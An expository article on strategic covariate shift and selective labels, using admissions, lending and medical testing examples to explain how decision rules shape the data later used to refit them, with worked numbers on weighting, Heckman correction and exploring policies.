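# Strategic covariate shift in decision-making: how selection by decision makers changes the data they later learn from

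## How decisions produce the data that later decisions rely on

Strategic covariate shift is a change that people make in their recorded features in response to a decision rule. These features, called covariates, are the information the rule uses, such as test scores or income. If a lender announces that it penalizes debt, some applicants will pay down debt before they apply, and the lender will face a different pool from the one whose records it used to write the rule. The lender's decisions also limit its data, because it finds out whether someone repays only if it made the loan. A decision maker, meaning an institution that accepts or rejects people and later learns from the results, therefore partly determines the data it learns from.

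### A college that refits its rule every year

College admissions illustrate how decisions shape the data available for later ones. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) describes a college that predicts an applicant's college grade point average (GPA) from covariates such as high-school GPA and the score on the SAT, a standardized admissions test. In this model, the college eventually sees the college GPA of everyone it assesses. *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection* (Vo, Aadil and colleagues, 2024) adds the rejections that real admissions offices cannot avoid, and the college never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

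Suppose the college starts with several years of records on past students. It fits a formula that predicts college GPA from the two scores, and publishes the formula together with a cutoff. One applicant, who would have scored 1240 on the SAT without preparing, sees how much weight the formula gives the test, takes a preparation course and reports 1300. The course takes time away from chemistry homework. The college computes a predicted GPA for each of its 10,000 applicants and admits 3,000. For simplicity, suppose they all enroll. A year later, the college has college GPAs for these 3,000 students, but only the two scores for the other 7,000 applicants. It adds the new records to its data, re-estimates the weights and publishes a new formula, and the next class of applicants starts preparing for that one.

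Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, describe the same sequence in general form. In each round the decision maker publishes a model, the population responds, and the decision maker sees and scores everyone's covariates but sees outcomes only for people whose scores clear a threshold. Outcomes observed only after a certain decision are called selective labels. The paper's examples are bail and medical testing. A judge knows every defendant's criminal history but can observe reoffending before trial only among those released. A clinic has routine measurements for all its patients but a definitive diagnosis only for those it sends for the test.

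The college could fit its formula perfectly to the 3,000 records and still go wrong, because those records are not a random sample of its applicants, and the applicants would have looked different under another formula.

### The notation and the causal graph

Six symbols describe the loop.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the college example |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | baseline covariates | the SAT score and high-school GPA an applicant would have without responding to the rule |
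| $X$ | reported covariates | the scores on the application |
| $\theta$ | parameters of the selection rule | the published weights and cutoff |
| $W$ | selection | 1 if the college admits the applicant, 0 if not |
| $Y$ | outcome | college GPA |
| $O$ | unobserved influences on the outcome | family support, obstacles at college, fit with the place |

The college knows $\theta$, $X$ and $W$ for every applicant and $Y$ for those it admits. It never sees $O$, and in the usual arrangement it never sees $B$ either. Two applicants with different baselines can report identical scores, and the college cannot distinguish them using the application forms alone. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) starts from this loss of information.

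A selection rule maps $X$ to a probability of acceptance. A hard cutoff is the special case where that probability is always 0 or 1.

In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. Here $B$ and $\theta$ both point to $X$, since a reported score is the applicant's starting score plus whatever the rule induced them to add. $X$ and $\theta$ point to $W$ because the college applies its weights to the scores. $X$ and $O$ point to $Y$. $B$ and $O$ have no arrow between them but share causes. For example, a student whose parents went to college and can pay for tutoring tends to start with higher scores and also to do better at college for reasons the scores don't reflect. Harris and colleagues group these background factors as the applicant's "private type", and cite research linking socioeconomic background to both SAT scores and success in college. The college records $Y$ only if $W = 1$.

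The graph has no arrow directly from $\theta$ to $Y$, because publishing a formula affects a student's college grades only through what the student does to the scores. It also has no arrow between $\theta$ and $B$ or $O$, because the college fixes the formula before it sees this year's applicants.

For the outcome itself, both admissions papers use a linear model:

$$Y = X^\top \theta^* + O$$

The vector $\theta^*$ holds the causal parameters. Each entry gives the change in college GPA that would result from changing one score while holding everything else fixed. These parameters can differ greatly from $\theta$, the weights the college publishes. In the simulations of Vo and colleagues, the causal effect of the SAT centers on zero and that of high-school GPA on 0.5, values that Harris and colleagues had inferred from real data. An applicant in these simulations who improves only their SAT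 score can gain admission without becoming a better college student.

For an applicant whom the college rejected, $Y$ is a potential outcome, the GPA that this person would earn if admitted. It has a definite value even if no one measures it, so the 7,000 rejected applicants pose a missing data problem. Potential outcomes also define causal effects. The applicant who moved from 1240 to 1300 has one potential college GPA with the lower score and another with the higher, and the effect of the extra 60 points is the difference between them, although only one of the two can occur.

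(The letters vary from paper to paper. Valdrighi and colleagues use $O$ for the event of acceptance, and the 2026 paper on off-policy evaluation writes $x^b$ and $x^s$ for baseline and reported covariates and $\pi$ for the rule.)

### Confounding and common effects

Confounding arises when two quantities move together because something else causes both. High scorers do better at college partly because the circumstances that raised their scores continue to help them, but a regression of college GPA on test scores attributes the whole difference to the scores. Harris and colleagues showed this using partly simulated admissions data. They built the data so that the SAT had no effect on college GPA, but ordinary least squares still estimated an effect.

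That error does not harm pure prediction as long as students keep behaving as they did. It starts to matter once the college publishes the weight and applicants act on it. Harris (2024), in *Causal inference under incentives*, observes that research on causal inference has focused on its statistical side, whereas people who care which treatment they get may change the attributes they present.

Misleading correlations can come from a shared cause or, less familiarly, from a shared effect. A flashlight stays dark if its battery is flat or its bulb has blown. Across all the flashlights in a shop, the two faults are unrelated. Among the dark ones they are correlated, because if the battery is fine, the bulb has almost certainly blown. Statisticians call the shared effect a collider, and say they are conditioning on it when they look only at cases where it has a particular value.

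Admission is a collider because it depends on both the cutoff and the applicant's baseline. Suppose the college sets its cutoff at 1200 one year and 1300 the next, and the two pools of applicants are alike. Baseline is then unrelated to year among applicants, but the second admitted class will have higher baselines on average because it had to meet a higher cutoff. Because $B$ and $O$ share causes, that class will also tend to have more of the advantages that $O$ stands for. If the college attributes the whole difference in the two classes' grades to their scores, it mistakes the effect of $O$ for an effect of scores. Vo and colleagues give the general argument in an appendix to the 2024 paper. They show that $\theta$ and $B$ become dependent among selected applicants, and that $\theta$ and $Y$ also become dependent because $B$ is associated with $O$.

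### Selection, response and covariate shift

So a rule changes the data through selection, which determines whose outcomes the college sees, and through response, which changes what applicants report. Either can happen without the other. If a college kept its formula secret, it would still see grades only for the students it admitted, but applicants would have no published weights to aim at. If it instead admitted everyone and used a published formula to award a prize, it would see every student's grades, but students would still tailor what they report to the formula. The model of Harris and colleagues is of this second kind, with response but no selection.

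In each case, the college needs to know whether the old relation between scores and grades still holds. It does under covariate shift, where the distribution of $X$ changes but the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ does not. If students who report 1300 now earn the same grades as students who reported 1300 before, the college can keep using what it knows about each score and adjust only for how many students now have it.

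Selection on recorded covariates produces covariate shift within any one year. The admitted class has higher scores than the applicant pool, but if the college looked only at $X$, its 1300-scoring students are representative of its 1300-scoring applicants. This would not hold if an interviewer's unrecorded impressions also affected admission. At scores where the college admits nobody, it has no grades from which to predict how applicants would perform.

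The effect of applicants' responses is less predictable. Suppose 50 applicants have a baseline SAT score of 1300, and 72% of them would finish college with a GPA of at least 3.0. Another 100 have a baseline of 1250, and 60% of them would. All 100 in the lower group take a course and then report 1300. If the course teaches only test technique, 36 + 60 = 96 of the 150 applicants now at 1300 would reach a GPA of 3.0, so the chance at that score falls from 72% to 64%. If the course instead teaches things that students need at college, and the two groups have no unobserved differences, the 100 who moved up also have a 72% chance, and the chance at 1300 doesn't change.

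Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, prove the general version. Where a covariate merely correlates with the outcome, the outcomes at a reported value $x'$ become a mixture of the outcomes at every baseline value from which people moved there:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x') = \int_{x \to x'} \frac{p(x)}{p_\theta(x')}\, p(y \mid x)\, dx$$

The integral is over the baseline values $x$ that lead to a reported value of $x'$ under the rule. The 64% above comes from applying this formula to two baseline values. If the rule uses only covariates that cause the outcome, and these are independent of the outcome's unobserved causes, the change in outcomes exactly offsets the change in covariates. Then $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, and the result is covariate shift in the strict sense. If the rule also uses covariates that don't cause the outcome, or if the independence fails,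 $p(y \mid x)$ will generally change as well.

The admissions graph lies on the awkward side of this result, because its $B$ and $O$ share causes. The flashlight explains why. $X$ is a common effect of $B$ and $\theta$, so a reported 1300 under a rule that strongly rewards test preparation points to a lower baseline than a 1300 under a rule that ignores the test. A lower baseline in turn goes with a less favorable $O$. In symbols,

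$$E[Y \mid X = x, \theta] = x^\top \theta^* + E[O \mid X = x, \theta],$$

and the last term moves when the college changes $\theta$.

Some researchers assume that this difficulty does not arise. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, treat strategic response as covariate shift and call the assumption natural. In their example, a loan applicant has 20,000 dollars in savings and 40,000 dollars of debt, and faces a rule that weights savings at +5 and debt at −10. The applicant uses all the savings to halve the debt. For the assumption to hold, this person must be as likely to repay as someone who had no savings and 20,000 dollars of debt all along. That may be true, since the two now have the same debt and cash, but a habit of saving probably helps predict repayment, and the new record no longer shows it. The assumption is still more generous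 to applicants than the older convention in this literature, which treats every change as gaming that leaves the true outcome unchanged. Valdrighi and colleagues allow that a manipulated loan application can change the relation between covariates and repayment, while a real improvement in someone's finances can leave it intact.

The name "strategic covariate shift" can therefore wrongly suggest that $Y$ given $X$ always stays fixed. In the 2026 paper, Vo and colleagues use the name only for the response route, and define it as the probability that an applicant with given original covariates, after a given first decision, ends up with a particular new set of covariates under the rule. In their lending model, the remaining influences on the outcome are events after the decision, such as an unforeseen expense, and are unrelated to the covariates, so $Y$ given $X$ (and the decision) does stay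 fixed. They acknowledge that such influences are correlated with the covariates in many real settings, as they are in the 2024 admissions model. In general, the term covers any change in covariates that applicants make in response to a rule, whether or not $Y$ given $X$ stays fixed.

The 2026 model does not cover selection, because its outcome is the bank's profit, which the bank can record even for people it turns down. A college, however, re-estimates its formula using records only from the applicants it admitted, who had prepared for the previous formula.

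## What selection does to the observed data

Suppose that applicants ignore the rule and report their baseline covariates, so that only selection shapes the data. Write $\pi(x)$ for the probability that the decision maker accepts an applicant with covariates $x$. The cases with observed outcomes then follow the distribution

$$P_\pi(x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,\pi(x)\,P(x)}{P(W = 1)}$$

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) says that the decision rule induces the distribution of the recorded data. Each kind of applicant's share of the records is its share of the applicant pool multiplied by its acceptance rate and divided by the overall acceptance rate. Applicants of a kind that the rule accepts more often than average therefore make up a larger share of the records than of the pool, and those it accepts less often make up a smaller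 share.

By Bayes' theorem, the factor that multiplies $P(y \mid x)P(x)$ is $P(W = 1 \mid x, y)$, the chance of acceptance for someone with covariates $x$ who would go on to have outcome $y$. The formula uses $\pi(x)$ instead, which is correct only if, among people with the same covariates, those who would do well are as likely to be accepted as those who would do badly. Kilbertus and colleagues make this assumption. It holds if the decision follows a rule based only on recorded covariates, but it usually fails if unrecorded impressions, like those of the college interviewer, affect the decision.

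### Selection on recorded covariates

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants and records one covariate, a credit score that is either high or low. If given a loan, 90% of the 500 high-score applicants would repay it, as would 60% of the 500 low-score applicants. The bank lends to 80% of the high-score applicants and 20% of the low-score ones, choosing at random within each group. It makes 400 high-score loans, of which 360 are repaid, and 100 low-score loans, of which 60 are repaid. The repayment rate in the bank's data is therefore 420 out of 500, or 84%. If the bank had lent to everyone, the rate would have been 750 out of 1,000, or 75%.

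The repayment rates within each score are still right. The bank can look at its 100 low-score loans and see that 60% were repaid. The overall rate is wrong because borrowers have a different mix of scores than applicants do. If the bank fits one straight line through many scores instead of estimating each score separately, the line will fit best where the loans are concentrated, and selection can distort the estimates at other scores.

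Inverse propensity weighting corrects the mix. It counts each accepted applicant as one over their probability of acceptance, so a high-score loan counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 applicants and a low-score loan as 1/0.2 = 5. The 360 high-score repayments become 450 and the 60 low-score repayments become 300, which restores the 750 in 1,000. In general,

$$E\left[\frac{W\,Y}{\pi(X)}\right] = E\left[\frac{\pi(X)\,E[Y \mid X]}{\pi(X)}\right] = E[Y]$$

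The first step uses the assumption that acceptance is unrelated to the outcome once the covariates are fixed, and the division requires that $\pi(X)$ never be zero. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses similar conditions to determine how well a new algorithm would perform. It assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the covariates and that there is strict overlap, meaning that the chance of observing an outcome stays above some fixed positive value.

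Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Each low-score loan stands for five applicants, so one more default among these loans lowers the estimated repayment rate by half a percentage point, four times as much as one among the high-score loans.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis by biopsy only in patients whose screening test is abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

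Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients with a given scan result to everyone with that result. Applying the rate of two thirds to the 100 patients with abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and applying the rate of one eighth to the 400 with normal scans gives 50. The scan therefore catches 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Weighting each biopsied patient by the inverse of the biopsy rate for their scan result gives the same answer.

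Selection does not bias every quantity in this example. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that a test's predictive values, the chances of disease given each result, stay unbiased if referral depends only on that result. But the same data give a badly wrong estimate of sensitivity, the chance of a positive result given disease. A bank could likewise estimate the repayment rate at each score correctly but misjudge what share of good borrowers its score identifies.

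Unrecognized verification bias used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and a later review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies.

Correcting for it can also fail when the important cases are few. In the 500-patient example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, 87% if one did and 100% if none did. Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The true AUC was 0.75. The corrected estimates were right on average, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. A large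 dataset can therefore contain very little information about the people the decision maker usually turns away.

### Selection on unrecorded information

Now suppose that half of the bank's low-score applicants have stable jobs and repay at 80%, while the other half repay at 40%. The low-score average is still 60%. This time a loan officer asks applicants about their jobs and lends to 100 low-score applicants who have stable ones. The bank records the score, the decision and the repayment, but nothing about jobs. Its files will contain 80 repayments on 100 low-score loans.

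Weighting by the score doesn't help. Each low-score loan counts as five applicants, as before, and the bank estimates a low-score repayment rate of 80% and an overall rate of 85%, when the true figures are 60% and 75%. Of the 300 low-score applicants who would have repaid, the officer accepted 80, or 27%. Of the 200 who would have defaulted, the officer accepted 20, or 10%. Weights based on these two probabilities would give the right answer, but the bank can't calculate them without knowing whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

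The bank also cannot detect the problem from its records. They would look the same if 80% of all low-score applicants repaid and the officer chose among them at random. Without further assumptions, the 400 rejected low-score applicants might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the bank can conclude only that the low-score repayment rate is between 16% and 96%.

The economist James Heckman worked out a famous model of this situation for wages. Economists see a woman's market wage only if she has a job, and women who take jobs may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect pay. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in revised form in 1979, used one equation for the outcome and another for selection. In the notation of the admissions model,

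$$Y = X^\top \theta^* + O, \qquad W = 1 \text{ if } Z^\top\gamma + V > 0$$

where $Z$ holds the recorded influences on selection and $V$ the unrecorded ones. Assume that $O$ averages zero in the whole population whatever the covariates. Among the selected,

$$E[Y \mid X, Z, W = 1] = X^\top \theta^* + E[O \mid V > -Z^\top\gamma]$$

If $O$ and $V$ are independent, the last term is zero and ordinary regression on the selected cases works. In the bank example, job stability is part of both $O$ and $V$, so the term is positive for the low-score borrowers. A regression without this term has an omitted variable, and Heckman used this to recast what had looked like a missing-data problem as an omitted-variable problem.

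Selection can make factors with no effect on the outcome appear to have one. Heckman mentions young children, who affect whether a woman works. In a regression on working women, having young children may seem to change wages even if it doesn't.

Heckman's remedy was to estimate the missing term. If $O$ and $V$ have a joint normal distribution and $V$ has variance one, it equals

$$\mathrm{Cov}(O, V)\,\lambda(Z^\top\gamma), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

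where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The function $\lambda$ is close to zero for people who were almost certain to be selected and large for people who were unlikely to be. The analyst first estimates $\gamma$ from who works and who doesn't, then calculates $\lambda$ for each worker and adds it to the wage regression.

This method gets around the bank's problem by assuming a particular distribution for the unrecorded influences. It works best with a variable that changes the chance of selection but not the outcome. Without one, $\lambda$ is a nonlinear function of covariates already in the regression, and the correction depends heavily on the assumption that the unrecorded influences are normally distributed. Selection bias also isn't always large. When Heckman applied the method to women aged 30 to 44 in a 1967 survey, he found that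 selection affected estimates of how much they worked, but found little sign of it in their hourly wages.

In machine learning, the term "selective labels" goes back to Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The "unobservables" in its subtitle include things a judge notices at a bail hearing that are not in the file. Even a complete account of the judge's reasoning might not explain which defendants' behavior after release is observed. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, a judge may set bail that the defendant then has to pay, so release can also depend on whether the defendant has the money.

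### Applicants who are never accepted

If the bank had recorded employment, it could have separated the two kinds of low-score applicant. The officer accepted 100 of the 250 with stable jobs, so the records would have shown their 80% repayment rate. The officer accepted none of the other 250, so the bank would also have seen that it had no repayment data for a quarter of its applicants.

For such applicants $\pi(x) = 0$, so there are no observed outcomes to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is normal with selective labels, because human decision makers reject the clearest cases every time. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of a racist policy that rejects everyone from one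 demographic group. A hard cutoff also sets $\pi(x) = 0$ for everyone below it, though accepting some of them at random can supply the missing outcomes.

A fitted model will still make predictions for these people by extrapolating. Suppose the bank lends only to applicants with scores of 700 or more, and finds that 95% repay at a score of 800, 90% at 750 and 85% at 700. A straight line through these points predicts 75% at 600. If repayment falls off faster at low scores, the true rate might be 60%, and the bank could not discover this by making more loans above 700.

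De-Arteaga and colleagues studied this in 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the data show whether a child was placed outside the home within two years only for those referrals. A model trained on the investigated referrals gave fairly low risks to the ones that workers confidently screened out, agreeing with the workers. The researchers then altered the outcomes so that the screened-out referrals were safe by construction. The model trained on the investigated referrals did not generalize to the ones that workers had confidently screened out. Tests on the investigated referrals did not reveal this failure, which appeared only when the researchers added the screened-out referrals to the test data and counted them as safe.

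### A heart test that ranks patients backwards

Unrecorded information can inflate an average and, worse, make a model rank people in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, study this in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, clearly shows some forms of the condition but can miss others. Confirming the diagnosis requires an invasive examination of the arteries through a catheter, which doctors order partly because of symptoms and blood tests that an ECG model does not receive.

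In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have disease that the ECG can't detect. Of 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs, 100 have this hidden disease and another 300 have disease that the ECG detects. Doctors catheterize 90% of the patients with abnormal ECGs, whether or not they have disease. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors catheterize 90 of the 100 who have hidden disease, because those patients have worrying symptoms, and only 90 of the 900 who are healthy.

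| | Disease among the tested | Disease among the untested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 90 of 180 (50%) | 10 of 820 (1%) |
| Abnormal ECG | 360 of 900 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A model that fits the tested patients perfectly will assign a higher risk to a normal ECG than to an abnormal one. If doctors apply it to untested patients, it will direct them to the wrong people. Testing is a collider because it depends on both the ECG and other factors, so a tested patient with a normal ECG probably had some other reason for the test.

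The researchers looked for this reversal in emergency department data from an urban academic hospital, with 2,437 visits that led to catheterization within 10 days and 65,854 that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. They further trained three existing ECG models on catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterized patients, the models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. The untested patients had no coronary diagnosis, so the researchers checked the predictions against major adverse cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which means that patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer events. However, the two groups were evaluated on different outcomes, and the researchers acknowledge that these events are an imperfect sign of missed disease.

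In a second experiment, they trained a separate model for each form of the disease on data from Chongqing, where all 18,909 patients had undergone the invasive examination, and applied the models to the untested American patients. The model for complete blockages, which tend to show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709. The rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of its scores to 30.5% in the highest. The model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.310, and the event rate fell from 34.3% to 5.7% as its scores rose. A single model for all forms had an AUC of 0.517, close to chance.

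Selection may not explain all of the angina result. In the Chongqing data, a patient with unstable angina does not also count as having a heart attack, so the angina model learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack. Heart attack patients are at high risk of further events, which could reverse the ranking even without selection. The angina model also ranked the catheterized American patients backwards, with an AUC of 0.402 for the same events.

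The simulation is cleaner evidence because the researchers set the testing rule themselves. They made 70% of the disease undetectable from the model's input and made testing depend strongly on a clinical sign missing from that input. A model trained on the tested patients had an AUC of 0.378 among the untested. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the model's input, left the AUC at 0.378. Weights based on the true probabilities, which accounted for the missing sign, raised it to 0.638. The bank has the same problem, because its weights would have to account for what the loan officer knew about jobs. The researchers also reached 0.638 without weighting by training the model only on the detectable disease. A hospital can do this if its records distinguish the forms of the disease, even if it doesn't know why doctors ordered each test.

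### Whether a rejected applicant has an outcome at all

The discussion so far assumes that rejected applicants have outcomes, even though no one observes them. Kilbertus and colleagues instead describe the decision as determining whether there is an outcome at all, since someone who never receives a loan has no opportunity to repay it. If they are right, it is unclear what the 75% repayment rate for all 1,000 applicants refers to.

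Statisticians distinguish outcomes that exist but go unrecorded from outcomes that are undefined. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) reserves the term "censoring" for the first and calls the second "truncation by death". Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives as examples of the second the quality of life of patients who have died, the final test scores of students who dropped out, and the wages of people without jobs. He objects to filling in a zero for the dead, because that assumes a view about how bad death is compared with a poor quality of life.

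A patient who wasn't catheterized clearly has an unseen outcome, because the artery is blocked or clear whether or not anyone looks. The loan applicant is harder to classify, but differs from Rubin's dead patient because the bank could have made the loan. The bank's question is therefore about a potential outcome, as is the college's question about the students it rejected. This is consistent with the mathematics of Kilbertus and colleagues, who assign a distribution $P(Y \mid X)$ to everyone, including people the current rule rejects, and judge a new rule by its results in the whole population. For estimation, then, their description and the missing data description give the same result.

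The potential outcome is only as precisely defined as the conditions of acceptance. An applicant might repay a loan at 5% interest and default at 15%. The college in the admissions example could probably take one more student without affecting anyone's grades, but if it took all 7,000 rejected applicants, the crowding might change everyone's grades. A definition of the GPA a rejected applicant would have earned therefore has to state the number of other students.

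Both kinds of case occur in medicine, sometimes in the same dataset. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered under continued treatment. Some died after doctors withdrew life support. Their cases are like the bank's, because the doctors could have continued treatment. Others had a second arrest or multiple organ failure. Asking whether they would have recovered means imagining a different medical event as well as a different decision, and it is less clear what to imagine in the event's place. Three to five experts estimated each patient's chances, but Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as expert opinion, not as outcomes, because no one can check them.

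Truncation in Rubin's sense can still affect people whom the decision maker accepts. For example, a student who enrolls and then drops out has no final GPA. In Rubin's invented drug trial, the drug adds 200 points to the quality of life of patients who would survive with or without it. But survivors who took the drug average 700, against 750 for survivors in the control group, because the drug also keeps alive some sicker patients, who score 600. Comparing the survivors therefore makes the drug look harmful. A college that judges a tutoring program by the final grades of the students who stay could make the same mistake if the program prevents weaker students from dropping out.

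## Why a fixed cutoff cannot correct itself, and what random acceptance adds

A bank whose cutoff is too high turns away people who would have repaid. Its next dataset again contains only people above the cutoff, so no loan in it would reveal the mistake. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that some ways of repeatedly refitting a rule to such data never recover from a bad start, and that a bank can avoid this by giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. In their model, applicants do not respond to the rule, and acceptance depends only on recorded covariates.

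### The value of a selection rule

Let $Y$ be 1 if a borrower repays and 0 if not. The utility of a rule $\pi$ is

$$u(\pi) = E[W(Y - c)] = E\big[\pi(X)\,(P(Y = 1 \mid X) - c)\big]$$

where $c$, a number between 0 and 1, is the cost of accepting someone. A loan adds $1 - c$ if the borrower repays and $-c$ if the borrower defaults, and a refusal adds nothing. With $c = 0.7$, the bank gains 0.3 from a good loan and loses 0.7 on a bad one, so it breaks even on a group that repays 70% of the time.

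The best rule accepts everyone whose chance of repaying is at least $c$, so a fixed cutoff is ideal for a bank that already knows these chances. The difficulty is that banks have to estimate them from loans approved under an earlier cutoff.

Kilbertus and colleagues also account for fairness by subtracting a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(b_0 - b_1)^2$ from the utility. In their main case, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the acceptance rates of two demographic groups. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the penalty.

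### Why more data from the same cutoff does not help

Suppose the old cutoff rejects a group $V$ that would have repaid at a rate above $c$. The bank now looks for the rule that would have earned the most on its recorded loans. By Proposition 1, at least one of the highest-earning rules on those loans earns less on the whole population than the true optimum. The proof relies on the records containing nobody from $V$, so rules that differ only on $V$ earn the same on the recorded loans. One of the tied rules continues to reject $V$ and gives up the profit that $V$ would have brought.

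The bank might still choose a good rule, by luck or because its model extrapolates well. But collecting ten times as many loans above the same cutoff would not help it tell the rules apart.

Proposition 2 extends the argument to repeated refitting. Write $R_t$ for the set of applicants that the rule rejects in round $t$, and $R^*$ for the set that the best rule rejects. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update non-exploring if the new rule accepts nobody whom the old rule rejected, so that $R_t \subseteq R_{t+1}$. (The formula in the paper has the inclusion the other way round, but the verbal definition and the proof need this one.) If the first rule is too strict, $R_0$ contains all of $R^*$ and more. Under non-exploring updates the rejected set can only grow, so it never shrinks to $R^*$. If the update in round $t$ has a chance of at most $\delta_t$ of reopening something, then

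$$\Pr[\pi_T \neq \pi^*] \geq 1 - \sum_{t=0}^{T} \delta_t$$

This is a strong guarantee of failure only when reopening is very rare. With a 1% chance of reopening in each round, these chances add up to 1 after 100 rounds, and the bound no longer rules anything out.

Corollary 3 applies this to "error-based" learners, which change their decision rule only if it made errors on the training data. If a very cautious bank finds that all its borrowers repaid, an error-based learner has no errors to correct and never moves the cutoff. As stated, the corollary requires the rule to make no errors in the entire population, but the proof needs only that it makes none among the people accepted. The stated condition is odd because, without a fairness penalty, a rule that met it would already be optimal.

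### Learners that extrapolate

Many learners used in practice do start accepting applicants from score ranges they previously rejected. Kilbertus and colleagues give gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, as an example of an error-based method. But these models are commonly used to estimate probabilities, and they give applicants below the lowest observed score roughly the same estimate as the lowest-scoring borrowers. If borrowers just above a cutoff of 700 repay 85% of the time, a bank with $c = 0.7$ that followed such a model's estimates would start lending to everyone below 700 as well.

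The straight line from the earlier example would also lead the bank to accept some applicants it used to reject. The line predicted 75% repayment at a score of 600 and 70% at 550, so the bank would lower its cutoff to 550. If the true rate at 600 is 60%, the bank loses money on those loans but learns that the line was too optimistic. If the line had been too pessimistic, the bank would have refused these applicants and never learned that it was wrong. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes this asymmetry, in which the lender's model never corrects its false negatives (the good borrowers it refuses).

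*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proved that linear and logistic models can get stuck this way even if they start with a random sample of everyone. In its construction, a tenth of the population has features that share nothing with anyone else's, and its true value lies just above the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is a 70% repayment rate, such a group repays at 72%, and the bank begins with 100 loans to it. There is roughly a 30% chance that fewer than 70 of these borrowers repay. If that happens, the bank stops lending to the group, and loans to other people cannot correct the estimate because they carry no information about this group. The bank's losses then keep growing in proportion to the number of applicants.

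Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give a more general condition in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. They show that a greedy learner, which always takes the action that currently looks best, can get stuck whenever there is a "decoy", meaning a false model that leads to the wrong action but correctly predicts that action's payoff. Decoys are common in lending because the payoff from a refusal is zero whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Suppose low-score applicants would repay at 80%, but the bank believes the rate is 60% and so refuses them. The bank expects a payoff of zero and gets zero, so it can correct its belief only if its other loans rule that belief out. They would do so if repayment followed a known kind of curve and the bank had loans at many different scores. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that greedy learning seems to need both varied cases and a model with a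 fixed parametric form.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested an extrapolating learner in a simulation based on FICO credit scores, which in their data run from 300 to 820. The applicants were 80% white and 20% Black, and $c$ was 0.7. For each starting cutoff between 500 and 800, they drew 10,000 scores, fitted a logistic regression to the repayments of accepted applicants, and used the model to set a new rule. They then measured the new rule's utility on a million simulated applicants. Starting cutoffs of 650 or more led to essentially useless rules. A larger sample would not have helped, because the errors came from extrapolation. The useless rules also satisfied demographic parity, which means they accepted both groups at equal rates, so equal acceptance rates don't show that a lender is learning well.

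More lenient starting cutoffs led to nearly optimal rules. If repayment rises steadily with the score, a cutoff that starts below the right one rejects nobody who would be profitable, so Proposition 1 does not apply. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue from the proposition that it doesn't matter how low the starting cutoff is. The bank can tell that its cutoff is too low because fewer than 70% of the borrowers just above it will repay, but it loses money on the bad loans it makes in the meantime.

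### Exploring policies

An exploring policy is a selection rule that gives every kind of applicant a non-zero chance of acceptance. Formally, $\pi_0(x) > 0$ except on a set of applicants with total probability zero. Inverse propensity weighting needs this condition, called overlap, and here the bank creates it deliberately. The bank could do so by accepting every applicant with probability one half, or by accepting everyone above the cutoff and a random 5% of those below.

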